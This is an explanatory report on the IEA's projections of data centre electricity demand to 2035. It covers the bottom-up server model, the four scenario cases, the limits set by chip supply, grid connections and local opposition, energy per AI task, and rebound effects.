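# The IEA's Energy and AI scenarios to 2035: Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds

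## How the model turns server shipments into electricity demand

Data centres house servers, the computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Most training and use of artificial intelligence (AI) takes place in data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy data and advises its 32 member countries on energy policy, estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

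The IEA's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) projects electricity demand from data centres to 2035. Because the pace of AI adoption is uncertain, it models four cases. The Base Case, its central projection, follows current rules and industry forecasts of server shipments. The other three are sensitivity cases that change some of these assumptions. The Lift-Off Case assumes faster AI adoption, with chip supply and grid limits largely overcome. The High Efficiency Case meets the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case with less electricity. The Headwinds Case assumes slower AI adoption, weaker investment and tighter local and supply limits.

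Electricity demand of the world's data centres by case, as of April 2025 (2024: 416 TWh):

| Case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,719 |
| Base | 946 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 972 |
| Headwinds | 669 | 707 |

A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) revised the three sensitivity cases but left the Base Case for 2030 almost unchanged, at 945 TWh.

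### From shipments to installed equipment

The IEA took its method from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025), part of a series that goes back to 2007. This "bottom-up" method counts the machines, estimates how much power each one draws, and adds up the results. Other analysts work top-down from surveys and metered totals, or apply a growth rate to an existing estimate. The laboratory prefers counting machines because the usual top-down measures, such as data traffic, have become less closely tied to electricity use as equipment has improved. Applying a growth rate also carries forward any error in the original estimate.

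The model's main input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. This comes from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm, whose figures for the 2025 report cover 2019 to 2028. After 2028, the IEA continues the trend. It checks IDC's numbers against those of other research firms, including Omdia and SemiAnalysis.

The model then converts shipments into a stock of installed servers. A server stays in the stock from delivery until retirement, typically four to six years later, so the size of the stock depends on the assumed lifetime as well as the number of deliveries. The IEA derives the stock of storage drives from disk shipments and the stock of network equipment from the number of ports on the servers. Installed IT capacity is the combined power rating of the servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling. It is usually smaller than the capacity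 developers announce, because a new data centre fills gradually and may never fill completely.

The model separates two kinds of server. Conventional servers rely on central processing units, the general-purpose chips found in any computer. Accelerated servers, which companies use to train and run AI, add accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many calculations in parallel. A server with eight accelerators can have a rated power above 10 kilowatts (kW), while one with two stays below 2 kW.

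The model also sorts the equipment into three kinds of site:

- enterprise data centres, which a firm runs for itself (about 28% of capacity when the report came out)
- colocation and service provider data centres, which rent space or computers to customers (36%)
- hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (37%)

### From equipment to electricity

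Servers hardly ever draw the power on their specification sheets. That rating assumes that every component reaches its maximum at the same moment. In measurements of AI training on servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, average draw came to about three-quarters of the rating, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory settled on 70% for its model. The IEA's formula likewise starts from the most that a working server actually draws:

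server power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Idle power is what a server draws when it is switched on but has no work to do, around 35% of rated power in modern servers. Utilisation is the average share of a server's computing capacity in use over time. It often stays below 20% at enterprise sites and reaches 50% at well-run hyperscale sites. The IEA holds utilisation constant for storage and assumes 100% for network equipment.

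The last step adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply through power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The IEA sets it by type of site and by regional climate, and then sums over the three types of site:

data centre demand = sum over site types of (servers + storage + network) × PUE

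Suppose a server draws 10 kW at most and 3.5 kW when idle. At 50% utilisation, its average power is (10 − 3.5) × 0.5 + 3.5 = 6.75 kW, which comes to 59 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the 8,760 hours of a year. In a hyperscale site with a PUE of 1.10, overhead raises this to about 65 MWh. In an enterprise site, at 20% utilisation and the 2024 enterprise average PUE of 1.92, the same server averages 4.8 kW but uses about 81 MWh a year including overhead, and it does only two-fifths of the work. Idle power and cooling make up most of the difference, so the mix of sites has a large effect on total electricity demand.

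The published totals allow a similar check. In the Base Case, the world has 226 gigawatts (GW, or million kilowatts) of data centre capacity in 2030, including cooling. The load factor, meaning average power drawn as a share of installed capacity, is 48%, so annual demand is 226 GW × 8,760 hours × 48%, or about 950 TWh, against the IEA's 946. For the second formula, IT equipment uses 342 TWh in hyperscale sites, 266 in colocation and 124 in enterprise. Multiplying these by their PUEs of 1.10, 1.33 and 1.71 and adding the results gives 942 TWh. Rounding in the published PUEs explains the gap. These checks confirm the arithmetic but not the shipment forecast behind it.

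Neither formula includes a price or any effect of efficiency on demand. Cheaper computing may lead to extra use that cancels some or all of the energy saving, which economists call a rebound effect. The model can include this extra use only through the shipment forecasts or the assumed utilisation.

### What drives the Base Case to 2030

In the Base Case, data centre electricity demand grows by about 15% a year from 2024 to 2030, more than four times as fast as demand from all other sectors. The number of servers rises by over 60%, and about a third of that increase comes from keeping servers in use longer. Capacity grows faster, from roughly 100 GW to 226 GW, because the average server draws more power.

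The IEA attributes almost half of the net increase in data centre electricity demand by 2030 to accelerated servers and about a fifth to conventional servers. Cooling and other infrastructure add another fifth, and storage and network equipment about a tenth. Accelerated servers remain under 10% of all servers in 2030, but their combined capacity grows almost fivefold, compared with 1.8 times for conventional servers. Their electricity use rises by 30% a year, and that of conventional servers by 9%. Accelerated servers used 15% of data centre electricity in 2024, so growth of 30% a year would bring them to roughly 300 TWh in 2030, nearly a third of the total.

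Efficiency gains hold down total electricity demand. The average power usage effectiveness (PUE) falls from 1.41 to 1.29, mainly through better cooling and management, which saves around 90 TWh in 2030. Conventional servers also waste less power when idle. The IEA sees less room for operational gains in accelerated servers, which already run at high utilisation.

Data centres use just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and account for less than a tenth of the growth in global demand from 2024. Industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning each add more. The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centre demand, adding about 240 TWh and 175 TWh respectively.

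### Weak points in the inputs

The starting figure of 416 TWh is itself an estimate, because very few governments require data centres to report their electricity use and most operators do not publish it separately. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) describes historical data as "quite patchy and uncertain". Some published studies confuse the capacity a building could hold with the equipment in it, and others rely on outdated PUEs. According to the IEA, analysts who carefully compare many sources arrive at figures close to its own, but few have the time or the paid data to do so.

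The assumptions about how servers run are another weakness. Lifetimes, power draw, idle ratios and utilisation all come from estimates for the United States, and the IEA applies them to the whole world, including China, which has about a quarter of global consumption and large gaps in its data. The US estimates are also uncertain. In 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumed 40% utilisation for servers doing inference, which means running a finished AI model for users. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the laboratory's June 2026 update, cut this to 20% by 2030 because industry experts said that operators size their systems for peak hours and leave much of the capacity idle the rest of the time. With the laboratory's settings for idle and working power, this change lowers the average draw of an inference server from about 40%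 of its rated power to 30%. The experts could not provide measurements to confirm the lower utilisation figure, and some of them also suspected that idle power is higher than the model assumes. A scenario with 30% for both utilisation and idle power raises projected US demand in 2030 by a fifth.

Shipments probably matter more than either of these. Using a method they describe as broadly consistent with the IEA's, Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh for US data centres in 2030, compared with the IEA's 426 TWh. The two estimates for 2024 are close, at 192 and 183 TWh, so nearly all of the gap arises in the forecast years, and Smith and colleagues link it to different assumptions about shipments. Part of the gap may come from overcounting. IDC does not report how many custom AI chips, such as Google's tensor processing units, go to the United States, so Smith and colleagues assign the whole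 world's supply to it. But when they cut accelerator shipments by 15%, to allow for chips installed abroad and for further downward revisions, they still get 578 TWh, over a third more than the IEA. Replacing only the IEA's US figure with 649 TWh would raise its world total for 2030 to about 1,170 TWh, about two-thirds of the way from the Base Case to Lift-Off.

Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of the forecasts and found that expected shipments of AI chips in 2030 had fallen by as much as half, while expected revenue had risen. Buyers were moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Estimating electricity demand from shipments therefore also requires an estimate of the power each chip uses, which is partly guesswork for chips that are not yet on the market.

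Operators often cannot see what their customers run, so analysts use the electricity consumption of accelerated servers as a proxy for AI demand. By that measure, AI used 24% of server electricity and 15% of all data centre electricity in 2024. The proxy misses AI inference that runs on conventional servers and includes scientific computing unrelated to AI that runs on accelerated ones. The 15% also seems to leave out the electricity used to cool AI servers, because servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity, and 24% of 60% is close to 15%.

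### Why 2030 and 2035 have different standing

The IEA calls its results to 2030 projections and those to 2035 exploratory, because industry data cover only the next few years. A company can build a data centre in two to three years, so lists of planned projects reach only a few years ahead. Forecasts of chip and server production cover three to five years, and orders already signed make the early years fairly reliable. Power plants and grid lines take much longer to plan and build, so their planners need some idea of demand in 2035, even though no shipment data exist for that year. The IEA gives them scenarios to test decisions against, and marks the 2035 columns of its tables with a warning about the high level of uncertainty.

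The boundary is blurred, because IDC's forecasts in the 2025 report end in 2028 and the last two years of the projection already assume that a trend continues. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has overestimated server power this way before. Its 2016 report assumed that the power of the largest conventional servers would grow by 7% a year from 2007, reaching 20 kW by 2020. In 2024, the laboratory found that the most powerful servers of that kind on the market drew about 10 kW.

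## AI adoption, chip supply and grid limits in the Lift-Off and Headwinds Cases

The Lift-Off and Headwinds Cases make opposite assumptions about how quickly people and firms adopt AI, how much computing equipment the industry can make, and how fast data centres can get power. The IEA describes these assumptions in words. Its 2025 tables give capacity, PUE, load factor and electricity use for each case, but not the number of AI users, chip output or connection times. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the gap between two cases is due to each assumption. The tables do show that all three affect the amount of equipment.

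### More or less equipment, run in much the same way

World data centres in 2035 by case, as of April 2025:

| | 2024 | Headwinds 2035 | Base 2035 | Lift-Off 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total installed capacity (GW) | 97 | 160 | 277 | 404 |
| Installed IT capacity (GW) | 68 | 132 | 228 | 330 |
| PUE | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Load factor | 49% | 50% | 49% | 49% |

In 2035, Lift-Off has 45% more IT capacity than the Base Case and uses 44% more electricity, while Headwinds has 42% less IT capacity and uses 41% less electricity. Overhead and load factor barely differ between the cases, so almost all of the difference in electricity use comes from capacity.

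The small differences in PUE between the cases come mostly from the mix of sites. For each type of site, the three cases have the same PUE to within 0.01, but hyperscale sites, which have the lowest overhead, hold 44% of IT capacity in Headwinds and 38% in Lift-Off. Lift-Off adds most in enterprise sites, which have 61 GW of IT capacity, compared with 38 GW in the Base Case. This is a little surprising for an AI boom, because most AI computing happens in much larger sites.

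The cases also imply very different rates of construction. After subtracting retired equipment, IT capacity grows by an average of about 28 GW a year from 2024 to 2030 in Lift-Off, 18 GW in the Base Case and 9 GW in Headwinds. From 2030 to 2035, the averages fall to about 19, 11 and 2 GW a year.

### Why Headwinds levels off near 700 TWh

In Headwinds, total capacity hardly changes after 2030, rising from 158 to 160 GW. IT capacity within that total rises from 122 to 132 GW and is used slightly more heavily, so IT electricity use grows by 12%. Better cooling lowers the PUE from 1.28 to 1.20, which offsets about half of this increase. Total demand therefore rises only from 669 to 707 TWh, or about 1.1% a year.

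AI use can still grow every year in this case, even though the stock of machines stays nearly the same size. By 2035, operators have replaced most of the machines that were running in 2030 with ones that do more computing per kilowatt-hour.

The IEA compares this plateau to the early 2010s. Between 2005 and 2015, internet traffic, mobile broadband subscriptions and active social media accounts each grew by more than 25% a year, while data centre electricity use grew by only 3%. The comparison is limited because much of the earlier saving came from moving work out of small enterprise sites and cutting idle power. According to the IEA, the industry has already made most of that move, and AI servers already run at high utilisation. The plateau also requires demand for computing to grow no faster than efficiency. Otherwise, operators would have to add servers, and electricity demand would rise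 again.

### Adoption and investment

In Lift-Off, stronger demand for AI and other digital services leads companies to install more accelerated servers for complex, energy-intensive work. In Headwinds, people and firms adopt AI more slowly, AI companies struggle to make money from it, and investors pull back. According to the IEA's 2026 update, higher interest rates or trade restrictions could also push the outcome toward Headwinds.

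The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. The data centre growth it projects requires $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030. Technology companies cannot fund all of this themselves, so the pace of construction depends partly on whether lenders and shareholders expect a return.

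Growth in AI use and electricity demand so far is evidence against the Headwinds Case. Over the year before the update, major AI providers reported a threefold increase in active users and a fivefold increase in revenue, which implies that revenue per user rose by about two-thirds. Data centre electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, and demand from AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The 2025 cases imply average growth to 2030 of about 8% a year in Headwinds, 15% in the Base Case and 20% in Lift-Off. Demand would now have to grow by less than 7% a year to match the Headwinds figure for 2030. However, one year is weak evidence about 2030, because companies ordered much of the equipment they switched on in 2025 well before that year.

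Spending has also risen faster than it would in the Headwinds Case. In April 2026 the IEA reported that the leading technology companies planned $715 billion of capital expenditure for the year, 75% more than in 2025. By the end of October, five large technology companies were set to spend up to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026).

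Spending is an imperfect guide to electricity demand, because part of the increase pays for more expensive components. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, $828 billion would buy roughly 17 to 21 GW of AI data centres. That is closest to the Base Case, in which total capacity, including cooling, grows by an average of about 22 GW a year to 2030, compared with about 10 GW in Headwinds and 35 GW in Lift-Off. The estimate could be too high, because the five companies spend some of their money on other things, or too low, because others build data centres too.

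The financing looks less secure. In 2026 the largest companies' capital expenditure was set to absorb almost all their operating cash flow, and AI companies had already issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors became more cautious from late 2025. The market value of the big cloud companies stopped growing, and the "neo-clouds", newer firms that rent out AI computing, lost almost all the gains they had made since March 2025. The mood worsened in autumn 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez linked a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, to fears about AI spending. In November, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data centre construction.

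Headwinds would begin under these conditions only if companies also cut their spending, and in October their planned spending was still growing. Falling share prices would affect electricity demand only after a delay, because companies have already paid for or ordered the servers that will arrive over the following months.

### Chip supply

The IEA assumed in 2025 that chip production could expand quickly in the Lift-Off Case, with "minimal inertia" and no shortage of high-performance chips. In the Headwinds Case, it assumed that a tight supply chain would delay new capacity. The IEA worded the Lift-Off assumption more cautiously in its 2026 update, in which manufacturers resolve the bottlenecks "over time".

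Memory chips have become scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor and feeds it data very quickly. According to the IEA, the leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes up three times as much silicon wafer capacity as ordinary memory, so a factory that switches to high-bandwidth memory can produce fewer gigabytes. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes around two years to bring into operation, and the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

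Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA considers this broadly in line with the additions in its Base Case. However, the limit makes Lift-Off hard to reach by 2030. If IT capacity grows at the Base Case's average rate through 2027, it would then have to grow by about 37 GW a year for three years, twice that rate, to reach Lift-Off's 233 GW in 2030. The IEA now places Lift-Off closer to the Base Case in the near term.

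Chip supply could also fall short of the Base Case. Chip factories use helium for cooling and cleaning, and advanced production has no substitute for it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. By April 2026 manufacturers were using inventories and other suppliers to keep production going. A long interruption to helium supplies would make Headwinds more likely, while new memory factories would make Lift-Off more plausible after 2027.

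### Waiting for a grid connection

In many places, a grid connection takes longer to get than a data centre takes to build. The IEA collected these waiting times for its 2025 report:

| Place | Reported wait for a new data centre |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | up to 10 years |
| Germany | up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Kanto, the region around Tokyo | more than 5 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
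| United States | 1–3 years (California 3, Northern Virginia up to 7) |
| Italy, Malaysia | under 3 years |
| Queensland, Australia | more than 2 years |
| Dublin, Ireland | new connections paused until 2030 |

The figures come from government documents, the trade press and an IEA survey. Some are typical waits and others are maximums, so they do not give a strict ranking.

Faster paperwork would solve only part of the problem. Stalled generation projects hold up the connection queue in Great Britain, and grid operators in many countries lack staff. But where the lines are already full, operators cannot connect even priority projects. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies and two to four in emerging ones. The cost of managing congestion tripled in Germany, Great Britain and the United States between 2019 and 2022. It fell in 2023 because natural gas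 became cheaper, but the volume of congestion kept rising in Germany and Great Britain, the two countries with data.

The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity that the Base Case adds by 2030. It compared the locations of planned sites with local congestion, grid policies and connection times, then modelled several scenarios for how many sites would face delays.

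Grid delays can explain less than two-fifths of the capacity shortfall in Headwinds. The Base Case adds 129 GW of total capacity from 2024 to 2030, and Headwinds has 68 GW less capacity than the Base Case in 2030. If grid delays kept 20% of the Base Case additions from opening by then, capacity would be about 26 GW lower. This figure is calculated from the IEA's tables and is not an IEA estimate. It probably overstates the role of grids, since some delayed sites would still open before 2030 and some servers would go to other sites instead. Most of the shortfall must come from weaker demand, less investment or scarcer equipment.

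Waits for grid connections and equipment had not eased by April 2026. The IEA reported that connections could take five to ten years in many jurisdictions, transformers two to three years and gas turbines around five. In Texas, large electricity users, about three-quarters of them data centres, had requested 63 GW of connections by December 2024. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 GW, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW.

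A queue of this size reflects both strong demand, as in Lift-Off, and a grid that cannot keep up, as in Headwinds, so it is not clear evidence for either case. It also contains many projects that nobody will build. Grid operators are responding with larger deposits, stricter tests of readiness and connections that allow them to cut supply at busy times. Lift-Off assumes reforms like these, but the IEA expects progress to take time. In November 2026 the agency was still warning of strain on grids, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

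### Ways around the grid

In the IEA's 2025 Lift-Off Case, data centres mostly work around grid limits by moving to places with spare power, adjusting their consumption when the grid is under stress, and generating more of their own electricity. The case does not assume that grid operators build lines much faster.

Developers can build data centres for AI training and some uses of finished models far from customers because this work can tolerate a delay in sending data, but they have made limited use of this option. The IEA's 2026 update defines a cluster as data centres with a combined designed capacity of at least 500 megawatts within a radius of 100 kilometres. Existing clusters contain about 65% of the capacity under construction and nearly 55% of the capacity that developers have announced but not started. If developers completed everything they have announced, the share of all capacity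 in clusters, including new ones, would rise from about 60% to more than 70%.

New clusters can be consistent with flexible siting. In Texas, some are forming away from the big cities and close to energy resources, much as Lift-Off assumes. In Northern Virginia, however, nearly all planned projects are in or next to the existing cluster, where connection waits are among the longest in the country. Moving to a new place does not guarantee a connection either. Alberta, in Canada, set out to attract data centres and received requests for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. Its grid operator then imposed a temporary limit of 1.2 GW.

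Flexible operation has more potential in theory. The IEA calculated in 2025 that existing electricity systems could supply all the commercial data centres added by 2035 in the Base Case without raising peak demand, provided that these sites drew less power from the grid for up to 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. During those hours, they could switch to backup power or postpone some of their computing. The calculation covers peak demand across a whole electricity system, so local lines could still lack the capacity for a particular site. It also covers only technical feasibility, whereas Lift-Off requires operators to agree to such reductions on a large scale.

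In Lift-Off, more data centres rely on their own power plants, including gas-fired ones, and use the grid as a backup. Developers in the United States have announced many such projects, but the IEA found through satellite tracking in 2026 that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. An onsite gas plant must have 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs, because AI computing causes rapid swings in power use and some generators will be out of service at any time. These projects also need gas turbines, and turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025.

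The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas power by 2030. Lift-Off has 79 GW more total capacity than the Base Case in that year, so even 27 GW would cover only about a third of the difference. Onsite gas makes Lift-Off somewhat more likely, but most of the extra sites would still need the grid.

### Local opposition

Lift-Off also assumes that spreading data centres out will reduce local resistance to them. Headwinds assumes tighter local limits, and evidence from the United States increasingly supports that assumption. Opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures cited by the IEA. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, Political Wire reported that month in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly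 Every Ballot Measure*.

A developer who loses a local vote can often build elsewhere, and at least 37 states offered data centres tax incentives in late 2025. Counting blocked projects may therefore greatly overstate the loss of total capacity. But if opposition spreads, the industry could also lose those incentives and have fewer places to build. The United States accounts for about half of the capacity that developers have announced worldwide, so restrictions across many states would move the global total towards the Headwinds Case.

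## Efficiency gains in the High Efficiency Case

In the High Efficiency Case, data centres meet the same demand for AI and digital services as in the Base Case but use 972 TWh of electricity in 2035 instead of 1,193 TWh, according to the IEA's 2025 tables. The difference is 221 TWh, or 18.5%, although the report's text gives the saving only as "more than 15%".

### Four ways to save electricity

Much of the saving comes from companies moving their computing out of enterprise data centres and into more efficient colocation and hyperscale sites.

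Cooling also improves, and the average PUE falls to 1.13 in 2035, compared with 1.21 in the Base Case. Hyperscale sites have little room to improve, with a PUE of 1.09 in both cases. Older sites are hard to improve because much depends on the building's design and location, which determine whether it supports liquid cooling and how often it can be cooled with outside air. In its 2026 update, the IEA expects replacing inefficient sites to take years.

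Developers also write more efficient software and use smaller models for simpler tasks. Research cited by the IEA found that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months. Operators can save more energy by processing requests in batches, reusing stored results and calculating with less precise numbers. But competition and user expectations push companies to offer more powerful models than many tasks need.

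Finally, operators install more specialized chips in place of general-purpose GPUs. Over the past decade, the computing per watt of leading AI chips has risen by 30–40% a year, though progress is slowing. The Base Case already includes further hardware improvements, so the High Efficiency Case needs gains beyond them.

The 2026 update adds a possible shift of AI work to phones, laptops and other devices. The model covers only data centres, so the shift would count as a saving even though the devices would use some extra electricity.

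### Where the saving appears in the tables

World data centres in 2035, electricity use in TWh:

| | Base Case | High Efficiency, as of April 2025 | High Efficiency, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,193 | 972 | 1,013 |
| Hyperscale | 466 | 472 | 480 |
| Colocation and service provider | 493 | 490 | 495 |
| Enterprise | 234 | 10 | 37 |
| IT equipment only | 985 | 864 | 895 |
| PUE | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

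Total demand equals IT demand multiplied by PUE. In the 2025 version, IT demand falls by 12% and PUE by 7%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the saving between the two:

ln(1,193 / 972) = ln(985 / 864) + ln(1.211 / 1.125)

0.205 = 0.131 + 0.074

IT equipment therefore accounts for 64% of the saving, or about 141 TWh, and lower overhead for 36%, or about 80 TWh.

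Most of the overhead saving comes from moving work to types of site with lower PUEs. If each type of site kept its Base Case PUE and only the mix of sites changed, the average would still fall to about 1.15. Better cooling within each type of site saves only about 26 TWh, nearly all of it in colocation.

The breakdown by type of site shows the role of migration more clearly than the IEA's text does. Enterprise sites use 224 TWh less than in the Base Case, slightly more than the total saving across all sites, while hyperscale and colocation use hardly changes.

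The 221 TWh saving cannot be attributed to migration alone. Work that leaves enterprise sites adds to electricity use at the sites that receive it, but software and chip improvements partly offset that increase. Enterprise IT equipment uses 146 TWh less than in the Base Case, while IT equipment at the other sites uses only 24 TWh more.

Under the server formula, the share of the IT saving that comes from migration depends heavily on the utilisation of enterprise servers. Suppose that idle power is 35% of maximum power and that servers at the receiving sites run at 50% utilisation. If enterprise servers run at 20%, the moved work would need about 82 TWh in its new location. Migration would then account for about half of the IT saving, and software and chips for the rest. If enterprise servers run at only 5%, the moved work would need about 26 TWh, and migration would account for almost all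 of the saving. The IEA publishes neither the utilisation rates nor the amount of work that moves, so the split cannot be calculated from its tables.

Whatever the split, the IT saving is modest compared with recent technical progress. If computing per watt improves by 35% a year, the energy needed for a given calculation falls by 12% in about five months. A whole fleet of servers improves more slowly, because operators keep them for years. Even so, a small error in the Base Case's assumed rate of progress could matter as much as the difference between the two cases.

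### How quickly enterprise sites could close

In the 2025 version of the High Efficiency Case, the total capacity of enterprise sites falls from 27 GW in 2024 to 3 GW by 2030. Servers last four to six years, so companies would have had to stop replacing almost all of them straight away.

In the Base Case, enterprise capacity doubles to 55 GW by 2030. More than half of the enterprise saving in 2035 comes from avoiding growth (128 TWh), and the rest from reducing use below its 2024 level (96 TWh).

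Market data give little support for enterprise sites closing this quickly. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) puts their share of world capacity at 32% at the end of 2025, down from 56% in 2018. The share fell because hyperscale capacity grew. John Dinsdale, the firm's chief analyst, told CRN that enterprise capacity had stayed roughly constant and was now getting a boost from AI servers. Synergy expects enterprise sites to hold 19% of capacity in 2031, Computer Weekly reported, while their share in the 2025 High Efficiency Case is under 2% in 2030. The two sources may define capacity differently, but hardly enough to explain such a gap.

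The IEA's own 2025 report also raises doubts about the High Efficiency Case, which depends on a shift away from enterprise sites that the report describes as "mostly tapped."

The 2026 update delays the closure of enterprise sites, which now have 27 GW in 2030, close to their present capacity, and 9 GW in 2035. This halves the total saving in 2030, from 154 to 77 TWh, or 8% of Base Case demand. The saving in 2035 falls less, to 180 TWh, because enterprise capacity still drops by two-thirds in the five years after 2030. The new timetable is more plausible than the original, but Synergy's data show no sign yet of such a drop.

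### Energy per AI task

The efficiency of individual AI tasks is improving much faster than the High Efficiency Case requires. According to the IEA, energy use per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), which reports Google's measurements of its own servers, found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. The 0.24 watt-hours includes energy used by idle machines and cooling.

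Further reductions look possible. Microsoft researchers estimated in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) that better hardware, software and models could together cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20.

At these levels, simple text queries barely affect the global total. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year even at 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of data centre demand in 2025.

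Other tasks use far more. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment:

| Task | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple of a short chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| One task given to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |

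A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent carries out a whole task by calling a model repeatedly and using other software. The IEA says video, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text tasks. Bahi's central estimates support a factor of hundreds for video and agents, but not for a typical reasoning answer.

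The figures for agents are the least certain because they come from two people's records of their own coding agents and depend on how much energy a model uses to reread stored text, which no provider discloses. Other research supports the finding that agents use more energy, though not the exact amount. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents process orders of magnitude more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, than chat or reasoning tasks do. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that energy use generally rose as researchers moved from a direct query to systems with one, two and four agents.

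A few heavy tasks can therefore use more electricity than many light ones. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that a tenth of requests accounted for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical energy figure per query by the number of visible prompts underestimated the total by a factor of 3.4 for present use, and by a factor of about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. These results depend on assumed task mixes and model designs, because providers publish little about either.

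If a billion people each gave an agent four tasks a day, at 150 Wh per task, the agents would use about 219 TWh a year, almost exactly the High Efficiency Case's original saving in 2035. If energy per task fell tenfold, each person would have to assign 40 tasks a day to use the same amount.

### Whether efficiency creates its own demand

The saving in the High Efficiency Case would shrink if greater efficiency caused people to use AI more than they would in the Base Case. In the 2025 version, the saving disappears if demand for AI and digital services in 2035 is 23% higher than assumed. Growth in agent use does not by itself contradict the High Efficiency Case, because the Base Case can include the same growth. The IEA has no case that combines high efficiency with faster adoption.

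This extra use is a direct rebound effect. *Expert Assessment* (2025) distinguishes it from an indirect one, in which people spend the time or money they save on other things that consume resources. When the extra use equals or exceeds the saving, economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led to greater coal use.

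*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) states that a direct rebound requires both improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning demand that responds to price. It argues that even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times more efficient, companies would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider deployment.

The size of the rebound depends on how strongly demand responds. Suppose that the price of computing falls by the same proportion as the electricity it needs, 18.5%. The price elasticity, written here as a positive number, measures the response:

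electricity use = 1,193 TWh × (972 / 1,193)^(1 − elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.5, electricity demand in 2035 is about 1,077 TWh, and roughly half of the saving remains. With an elasticity of 1, none of the saving remains. At 1.5, demand rises to about 1,322 TWh, more than in the Base Case.

However, some ways of saving electricity lower the price of AI much more than others. At $40,000 per kilowatt, an AI data centre costs about $8,000 a year per kilowatt if the owner spreads the cost over five years. The electricity to run that kilowatt all year costs about $700 at $80 per megawatt-hour. Better cooling therefore barely changes the price of AI and should cause little rebound. Software and chips that let each server do more work can lower the price much further, because they also reduce the number of servers a company must buy.

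Evidence on how users respond to lower prices is mixed. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models. Overall demand responded little to price, since many users paid more for better models. But some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new uses that total token use rose. Comparing models at different prices may also miss uses that become worthwhile only when prices fall across the whole market.

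Past data centre energy use provides some evidence against the rebound argument. Electricity use by US data centres almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, and many people feared runaway growth. Growth slowed around 2007, and demand was nearly flat in the early 2010s. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), a review, also cites a 340% rise in data centre workload with only a 20–70% rise in energy use. People clearly used more computing as it became cheaper, but efficiency improved almost as fast.

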